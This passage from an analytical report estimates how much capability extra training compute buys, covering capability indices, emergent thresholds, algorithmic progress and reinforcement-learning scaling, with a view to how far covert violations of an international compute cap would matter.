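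OpenAI's pretraining loss has also started to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

The table still holds if a better training recipe acts like a multiplier on compute, because that raises b and leaves k alone, so a doubling is worth as much as before. The optimisers in Ferbach and colleagues' experiments behaved roughly this way. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could also change k, and they lacked the data to test for it. With a recipe that benefits more from scale, every covert addition of compute would add more capability than the table shows.

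The factor of 3.69 used to convert benchmark gains to time horizons may be too high for this calculation. Ho and colleagues fitted it across models from different developers and periods, but the calculation here applies it to models that differ only in size. Over those years developers increasingly trained models to carry out long tasks, so time horizons may have risen more for a given gain in benchmark scores than they would have from extra compute alone. The direct measurements on the Llama models avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and Whitfill and colleagues advise giving them less weight.

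### One number for many skills

A single capability score works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' statistical model accounts for 71% of the variation on average. It predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which involves images. The errors are reversed for Gemini models.

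Such differences could matter a great deal under a treaty, because a covert project might spend all its extra compute on one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general slope could greatly understate how much a specialised model gains in its field from extra compute.

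The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Anthropic's own capability index doesn't match Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation for the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other multi-step work, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

A deeper objection is that the spacing of the scale depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers assumed in the formula. Benchmark results show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but not by how much. A different curve could keep the models in nearly the same order while widening the gaps at the top. Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but no outside measurement can confirm this.

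Time horizon has real units, but using it to measure capability raises a similar problem. If every extra hour counted equally, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe. Counting every doubling equally would instead make progress look steady. The multipliers in the table therefore show how much longer a rival's tasks could be, but not how much more capable its model is in absolute terms.

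Leading developers haven't agreed on a unit either. Pachocki proposed using loss, and Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, considers loss an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees a drawback in basing a limit on loss, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

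METR is finding time horizon harder to use as models improve, according to the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depends on judgement. One task was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The elasticities in the table come from work that can be checked automatically, and extra compute may add less capability on work that can't be.

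Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from the ECI with figures from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models completed in its own research, and 41 times as long as the equivalent at Google. A constant error of this kind would cancel out of the table, because it would multiply both sides of a comparison by the same factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that pattern holds, a given compute ratio increases the length of real research tasks that models can complete by less than either column of the table indicates.

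## Whether a small compute gap can cross a capability threshold

By the estimates so far, a model with 10% more training compute can handle tasks about 5% longer, which hardly seems worth a treaty dispute. But these figures are averages over many tasks, and averages can mislead. A model just above some threshold might do something its rival can't do at all, such as carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The argument has four premises:

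1. Some capabilities that matter for security appear over a narrow range of training compute, even though average performance rises smoothly.
2. Having such a capability is worth far more than almost having it.
3. The lawful model and the secret one lie on opposite sides of that range.
4. Nobody knows beforehand where the range is, so no compute gap is small enough to ignore.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

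*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of sudden gains, which researchers have argued about since. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, a version of Google's PaLM trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP did no better than chance, but one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP beat chance. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed the first version and ruled out the second.

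But the two PaLM models differ by a factor of eight in compute, and performance could have risen gradually or abruptly between them. Such data can't show that doubling compute would have been enough, let alone increasing it by 10%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of the jumps to how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an L-token answer right with probability of about pᴸ. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 90% raises accuracy from 3% to 59%. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing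 scoring rules.

Strict scoring explains many of the jumps, but that doesn't make them harmless. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an attack with one failed step may achieve nothing, so the strict score is often the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had already judged this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also criticizes some of the smoother measures, because a model can assign more probability to the correct option without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones.

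### The role of chance in training

More recent experiments suggest that sudden gains are real but partly random. Most earlier studies had trained one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on addition problems with up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that couldn't. As size increased, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method can't fully explain the split. The skill also required a minimum depth, since models with a single layer never learned it, however wide they were.

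*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. Its appearance coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement.

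A single model can therefore gain an ability suddenly, but extra compute only raises the odds of gaining it, and a run with twice the compute may fail to learn something that a smaller run learned. These experiments used small models and simple tasks, and nobody has trained hundreds of frontier models to see whether dangerous capabilities behave the same way.

Forecasting such gains is also unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on a given task usually followed no predictable scaling law, even with the training data held fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), however, cites work in which accuracy often follows a simple power law if developers control the training conditions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) found that,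 before a jump, results on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions and cancel out, so forecasting the two groups separately can give some warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

### A task of 100 steps

Long tasks seem especially likely to produce thresholds, because one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each with probability p. If errors are independent and the model can't repair them, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. Under the same assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a model can complete with reliability s as ln s / ln p. Halving a small per-step error rate roughly doubles that number.

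The compute ratios in the table are this report's own calculations, based on the two elasticities of time horizon from the previous section, 0.454 and 0.62.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% reliability | Compute needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.2% | 45% | 86 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 3–5 times |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 40–160 times |

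Small improvements per step add up, but the success rate rises continuously with compute. If a model starts with a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps, 10% more compute raises that chance to 38% or 39%, and twice the compute raises it to between 48% and 52%. On these assumptions, whatever the starting success rate, 10% more compute adds at most about 2 percentage points on a task of any length, and twice the compute adds at most 12 to 16.

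The gains may be smaller still. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the Chinchilla law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute. At that rate, doubling compute would raise success only from 37% to 41%. The elasticities are probably a better guide, because they are based on task performance rather than errors in predicting text.

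Real errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Models were more likely to make a mistake after seeing their earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It describes a pattern in which attempts either go well or derail completely.

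Evidence from METR's tasks is mixed too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results well. Ord withdrew this conclusion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) replies that the data can't establish this, because if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

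Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A model apparently tends either to succeed at a task consistently or to fail consistently. Extra compute may therefore, as the threshold argument supposes, turn a few failures into dependable successes instead of making every task slightly easier. But the average still limits how often this happens. A gain of 2 percentage points in the average is equivalent to one task in fifty changing from certain failure to certain success.

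### Three kinds of threshold

Some thresholds exist only because of how a test is scored. A model trained with 10% more compute, or twice as much, may pass a test that another model narrowly fails, even though the two can do almost the same things. A finer measure would show how close they are.

Reliability thresholds exist because users won't hand over work to a system that fails too often. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer Willison (2026) thought that two models released in late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line". He wrote that they were only incrementally better, but that many harder coding problems suddenly came within reach. This is one user's impression, but it matches what users would notice if a model crossed a reliability threshold.

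A doubling of compute could decide such a case, but only if the weaker model was already close to the threshold. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. By the same elasticities, a developer would need roughly 10 to 50 times the compute to raise its success rate on a task from 50% to 80%. Doubling compute would achieve only part of that improvement, and adding 10% would achieve very little. Many uses require 99% reliability, where the estimates are much less certain. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Fogelson and colleagues point out that an advantage at a fixed threshold is also temporary, because better hardware and algorithms eventually let developers with less compute reach the same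 threshold.

In a contest, the threshold is the rival's performance, so any advantage can matter. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this by training about 200 models to play Hex, a strategy board game, and having them play each other. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The paper compares this to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with r times its opponent's compute then wins with probability r/(1 + r), which is 52% for r = 1.1, 67% for r = 2 and 91% for r = 10.

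Jones measured a slightly steeper slope. Playing strength rose by 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, and on the Elo scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives exactly 400 points per tenfold increase for independent random tries, which is the lottery's slope. With 500 points, the chances of winning are 53%, 70% and 95%. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength as compute increased and found none.

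A 10% compute advantage barely changes the odds of a single contest, but it matters more over repeated contests. In the lottery model, a player with 10% more compute wins the majority of 101 independent rounds 68% of the time, and a player with twice the compute does so more than 99.9% of the time. Real conflicts rarely consist of many independent rounds under fixed rules, and the strategic consequences depend on much besides model quality. Extra compute also doesn't help a Hex player that already plays perfectly.

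### The chance that a threshold falls in the gap

For thresholds other than contests, the argument holds only if the two models fall on opposite sides of the threshold and its location is unknown in advance. If the parties knew where a dangerous capability began, they could set the cap well below it and tolerate small errors in compute accounting. A small gap is worrying because they don't know, but for the same reason a state can't count on a small violation to get it across the threshold.

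Suppose the parties know only that a capability threshold lies somewhere within the next hundredfold increase in compute, and that it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. If one model uses r times as much compute as another, the chance that the threshold lies between them is log r / log 100. That is 2% for a 10% gap, 15% for a twofold gap and 50% for a tenfold gap. With ten such thresholds, placed independently, the chance that at least one lies in the gap is 19% for a 10% gap and 80% for a twofold gap. The argument that extra compute could cross a threshold is therefore much stronger for a doubling than for a 10% excess, though most of those ten capabilities might not matter much to the balance between states.

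The calculation also assumes that both states use the same training recipe, but Wei and colleagues found that capability thresholds differ between recipes. Arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but in Google's LaMDA only at about 10²³, roughly five times as much. If two states' recipes differed that much, the one that complied with the cap could have a capability that the other lacked even after secretly doubling its compute.

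## What successive model generations show about compute and algorithms

The within-family slopes come from a few older open models. Another method compares successive generations of leading models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, and divides the capability gained by the compute added. Like any comparison across training recipes, this method also counts gains from better algorithms, data and post-training (the work done on a model after pretraining) as gains from compute.

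### Ten times the compute, five times the task length

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an online post, matches METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fits a straight line on logarithmic scales. Task length rose as compute to the power 0.694, so ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long, and twice the compute with tasks 1.6 times as long.

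The author put "kind of" in the title as a warning. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks, which must be due to better methods. Task length also correlated more closely with release date than with compute, as one would expect if methods were improving each year. When only OpenAI's GPT models were included, the estimate fell from 5 to 3.2, though that line was fitted to only four points.

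Effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) gives a sense of how large the overstatement could be. Suppose that while compute rose tenfold, better methods made each operation worth 3.4 times as much. Effective compute then rose 34-fold. With the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, that is enough to lengthen tasks fivefold, of which compute alone contributed a factor of 2.8. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

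### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI's models show the problem more sharply. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 2.65. Ho and colleagues' mean within-family slope predicts a gain of 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute. The table uses this slope to calculate the compute ratio that would account for each step if the training recipe had stayed the same.

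| Step | Gain in score | Compute ratio needed, mean slope | Range, slopes of 0.20 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 0.17 | 2.8 | 2.3–4.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.32 | 6.7 | 5–14 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 28 | 16–106 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.05 | 520 | 190–6,300 |

OpenAI doesn't publish the compute behind these models, so the ratios are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. If half a generation means a factor of ten, the within-family slope predicts a gain of 0.39 units from compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which is most of the 0.49-unit difference.

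Dividing the capability gained by the compute added fails at the next step, where it would give a negative number. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it made the largest gain in the table. Over the whole sequence, if GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, compute accounts for at most 0.39 of the 1.05 units.

Epoch AI attributes the drop in compute to a change of priorities. New post-training techniques for reasoning models let developers match a model's performance with much less pretraining, roughly a tenth as much according to an estimate based on limited data. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An inspector who measured only final training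 runs would have recorded a decline in compute while capability was rising quickly.

The same comparison can be made between companies. xAI released Grok 4 about a month before GPT-5 and used around five times as much training compute. At the mean slope, Grok 4 should have scored 0.27 units higher than GPT-5, but it scored 0.14 lower. GPT-5's recipe was therefore about 11 times as compute-efficient. Ho and colleagues note that mistaking a fivefold saving for one month's progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

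Mertens and colleagues, however, found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Their sample ends before GPT-5, so it mostly covers a period when developers got ahead by making models bigger. Compute seems to have been the main driver of progress in some periods and a minor one in others, so an average over both poorly predicts how much capability a developer would gain by secretly adding compute.

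### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of it usually include the effect of better data and post-training. At a rate of 6x a year, a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute.

Ho and colleagues measure the rate using C = k ln F + b, the formula behind the within-family slopes. They take k from the model families and calculate b, the quality of the recipe, for every other model whose compute is known. Among models that set a new capability record, b rose by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

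| Method | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, record-setting models | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient recipes | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, record-setting models, slope from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x |

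The intervals are so wide mainly because nobody knows the slope k precisely. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and their other figures imply that frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Together these give

annual compute saving = exp(0.55/k) / 4.5.

The numerator is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the rise in capability, and dividing by 4.5 removes the part that came from more hardware. Because the slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The saving is 3.5x a year with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, 5.9x with the mean slope, and 22x with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. These figures are close to the paper's family estimates, so those estimates depend heavily on a slope fitted to four models at a time.

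Whitfill and colleagues apply the same logic to time horizon. They divide its growth rate by the compute elasticity, then subtract the growth rate of compute. This gives a rate of algorithmic progress of 1.265 in natural logarithms, or about 3.5x a year. A low elasticity again produces a very high rate, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

Their method is also sensitive to the trend in time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models. If compute still grows 4.5-fold a year and the elasticity is still 0.454, this change raises the implied saving in compute from about 3x a year to about 40x. The higher figure probably shouldn't be taken literally, because the elasticity comes from models that predate reasoning training and the calculation assigns all the extra speed to algorithms.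 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a trend two to three times faster on three of four measures, all of them weighted toward mathematics and programming.

Treaty drafters can at least rule out the combination of large gains from cheating and a cap that soon stops limiting capability. For a given record of progress, the less compute contributed, the more algorithms must have contributed. If k is low, covert extra compute adds little capability, but the capability allowed under a fixed cap rises quickly. A high k makes cheating more effective, but the cap lasts longer.

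### The break in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put the break in the trend at February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times faster than before. This looks at first like evidence of much faster algorithmic progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Capability rose by more than one unit over that period, so nearly all of the gain must have come from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining improved rapidly again from GPT-5.3 onward.

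gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model it trained around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated research, and the company had enough spare compute to follow it with larger runs. On this account the steep fall is a delayed catch-up, and it won't necessarily continue.

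A rough calculation supports gw. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics reached about 0.76. The floor for this kind of text is unknown. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the fall would take about 13 times the compute if the floor is 0.5, 40 times if it is 0.6, and 125 times if it is 0.65. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year increases about 90-fold in three years. So unless the floor is quite high, ordinary growth in compute could have produced the whole fall since GPT-4 without any better algorithms. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the exponent comes from web text and an older training recipe, but it does mean that a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls isn't a sevenfold change in algorithmic progress.

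Capability scores have a similar pattern. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and scores for Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such acceleration. Anthropic's may simply have come from adopting reasoning training later, although many people attribute it to AI doing more of the research.

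The way loss is measured could also explain some of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token now covers more text, loss per token rises even if the model is no worse, which could have hidden progress in 2024. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects some kind of artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

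The graph does show that progress per unit of compute is uneven. A developer may gain little from pretraining for years and then a great deal in a few months. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If one came, a treaty based on the average past rate of progress would be badly calibrated.

### What this does to a cap in raw compute

A cap in FLOP limits training compute but not algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in effective compute. If efficiency improves 6x a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years be worth about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty began. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and to about 5 × 10²¹ after three. That last figure is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues starts to regulate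 training. At 3.5x a year, the cap after three years would be 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, still slightly above that threshold.

By comparison, a secret doubling of compute is small. The parties could work hard to keep each other within a few percent of the cap while both sides' lawful models improve by far more than that.

These projections assume that algorithms keep improving at the past rate, but a treaty might slow that improvement. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, the rate of improvement declines toward zero if the compute available for experiments stops growing. In a version that also counts researchers' labour, progress continues as long as the research workforce keeps growing, and AI systems could presumably provide much of that growth. Limiting research compute would therefore help keep a cap on training runs effective, but how much it would help depends on how far labour can substitute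 for experiments.

Limiting how far pretraining loss can fall, instead of limiting compute, would avoid part of the problem, because a better pretraining algorithm would count against the limit just as extra chips do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this useful but weaker than other ways of slowing AI development. One of their objections is that developers could game the limit. For example, a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would be terrible at predicting ordinary text and so stay within the limit. Lorica adds two worries from Anthropic's response: developers would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A treaty limiting loss would also be harder to verify, since inspectors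 can count chips from outside but need access to the model to measure its loss.

### Innovations that need scale

The calculations so far treat a better recipe as a constant multiplier on compute, but some innovations help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

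An innovation like that makes the slope steeper. Over those five orders of magnitude, effective compute grows 3.6 times as much as raw compute. If the extra gain is spread evenly, doubling raw compute multiplies effective compute by 2.16. With an elasticity of 0.454, each doubling then multiplies task length by 1.42 instead of 1.37. One such innovation barely matters to a treaty, but five would raise the factor to about 1.63, more than either study's central estimate.

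Some evidence suggests that real innovations work this way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year, which is much slower than most estimates for frontier models. Their tests were easy and the methods were all public, which may account for some of the difference. But they also argue that work on model design mattered mainly because it made large runs possible, by preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that appear as models grow. Better data may instead help small models more, because they have less capacity to waste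 on poor text.

If much of algorithmic progress depends on scale, a low cap works better than the 6x figure suggests, because lawful runs can't exploit techniques that help only in bigger ones. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) uses the same reasoning to raise the possibility that algorithmic progress would slow considerably once training compute stopped growing. But a large violation would also bring a greater gain. A state that secretly trained at a hundred times the cap could use methods that do little in runs under the cap, though it would first have to discover or adapt them, and small experiments might not reveal which ones work.

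## How reinforcement learning compute changes the estimate

The estimate that doubling compute lets a model handle tasks about 1.4 times as long is based on Llama and Qwen models from 2024 or earlier, which got most of their skill from pretraining. Leading models now also go through a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), the practice phase that follows pretraining. Capability responds differently to compute in this phase, so the estimate may be wrong for a model that gets much of its skill from RL.

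### How practice uses compute

RL needs problems whose answers software can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks. In the basic set-up of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt.
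2. A program marked every attempt right or wrong.
3. An algorithm compared each mark with the average for the same problem, then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Most of the hardware generates the attempts. Khatri and colleagues typically assigned 64 of their 80 chips to this and 16 to updating the model. The attempts provide little information for their length, because the model gets one mark for thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. As a model masters more of its practice problems, it therefore gains less from further practice on them.

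### Ten times the practice or three times the thinking

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares RL compute with answer-time compute, which a model uses while working on a question, mostly by writing out longer reasoning. The main data are two graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Increasing answer-time compute roughly a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

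A tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in answer-time compute, so it gives about the same gain as √10 ≈ 3 times the answer-time compute. OpenAI's later graph for o3 fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more RL GPT-5 had, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

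On these slopes, doubling RL compute adds about 5 percentage points on AIME and 10% more adds 0.7. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

Ord also tries to compare RL with pretraining. Jones's board-game experiments and an Epoch AI study both suggest that multiplying training compute by 100 helps about as much as multiplying answer-time compute by 1,000. Combined with the exchange rate between RL and answer-time compute, this implies that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would help as much as a millionfold increase in RL compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, doubling RL compute alone would then increase the length of tasks a model can complete by 11%, compared with 37% for doubling pretraining compute.

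Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence thin because the slopes were read off a few points on graphs with no numbers on the compute axis. The criticism of the axis is only partly fair, since Ord's revised paper reproduces a version with relative numbers. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and that better algorithms can steepen the curve. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a widely used older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

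Ord had linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information RL extracts per operation. In a comment on *How well does RL scale* (2025), the forum version of Ord's paper, a reader named Jacob pointed out that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope. Jacob also listed some causes that could change the slope, including attempts that get longer as training goes on. Ord accepted the correction and agreed that longer attempts were part of the explanation. As DeepSeek trained its R1 model, attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps, which would halve the slope.

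Jacob agreed with the calculation but noted that developers could limit the length of attempts. He guessed that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth roughly a 30- to 100-fold increase in RL compute, whereas Ord's figures imply 1,000-fold. On Jacob's guess, doubling RL compute alone would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by 17–23%. If the effects of the two stages multiply, doubling both lengthens tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 across Ord's and Jacob's figures, somewhat more than the 1.37 from doubling pretraining alone.

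Another commenter argued that RL raises the level of performance at which longer thinking stops helping, so that no amount of thinking would make GPT-4 as good as GPT-5. Ord agreed that most of what RL does is make longer reasoning productive, but replied that users then have to pay for the longer reasoning every time. Epoch AI agrees with both points. The exchange rate therefore applies only to tasks that both models can solve. On those tasks, a state that complies with a cap on training compute could offset a rival's tenfold advantage in RL by letting its own model think three times as long, which the cap doesn't restrict.

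### The S-shaped curve

Ord's straight lines can't continue forever, because a score can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how the curve bends. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of test problems the model gets right after RL compute C, and R₀ is its share before RL. A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

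The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 64.5% and B = 1.70, and the second half followed it closely. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings agreed to within about 2 percentage points. But these predictions extended to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

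With B = 1.70, doubling compute from C_mid takes a model from 50% to 76% of the possible gain, while doubling it from eight times C_mid takes the model from 97% to 99%.

The performance ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. A developer near the ceiling would therefore gain more from improving the recipe or starting from a stronger model than from doubling its RL compute.

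### Fits from 2026

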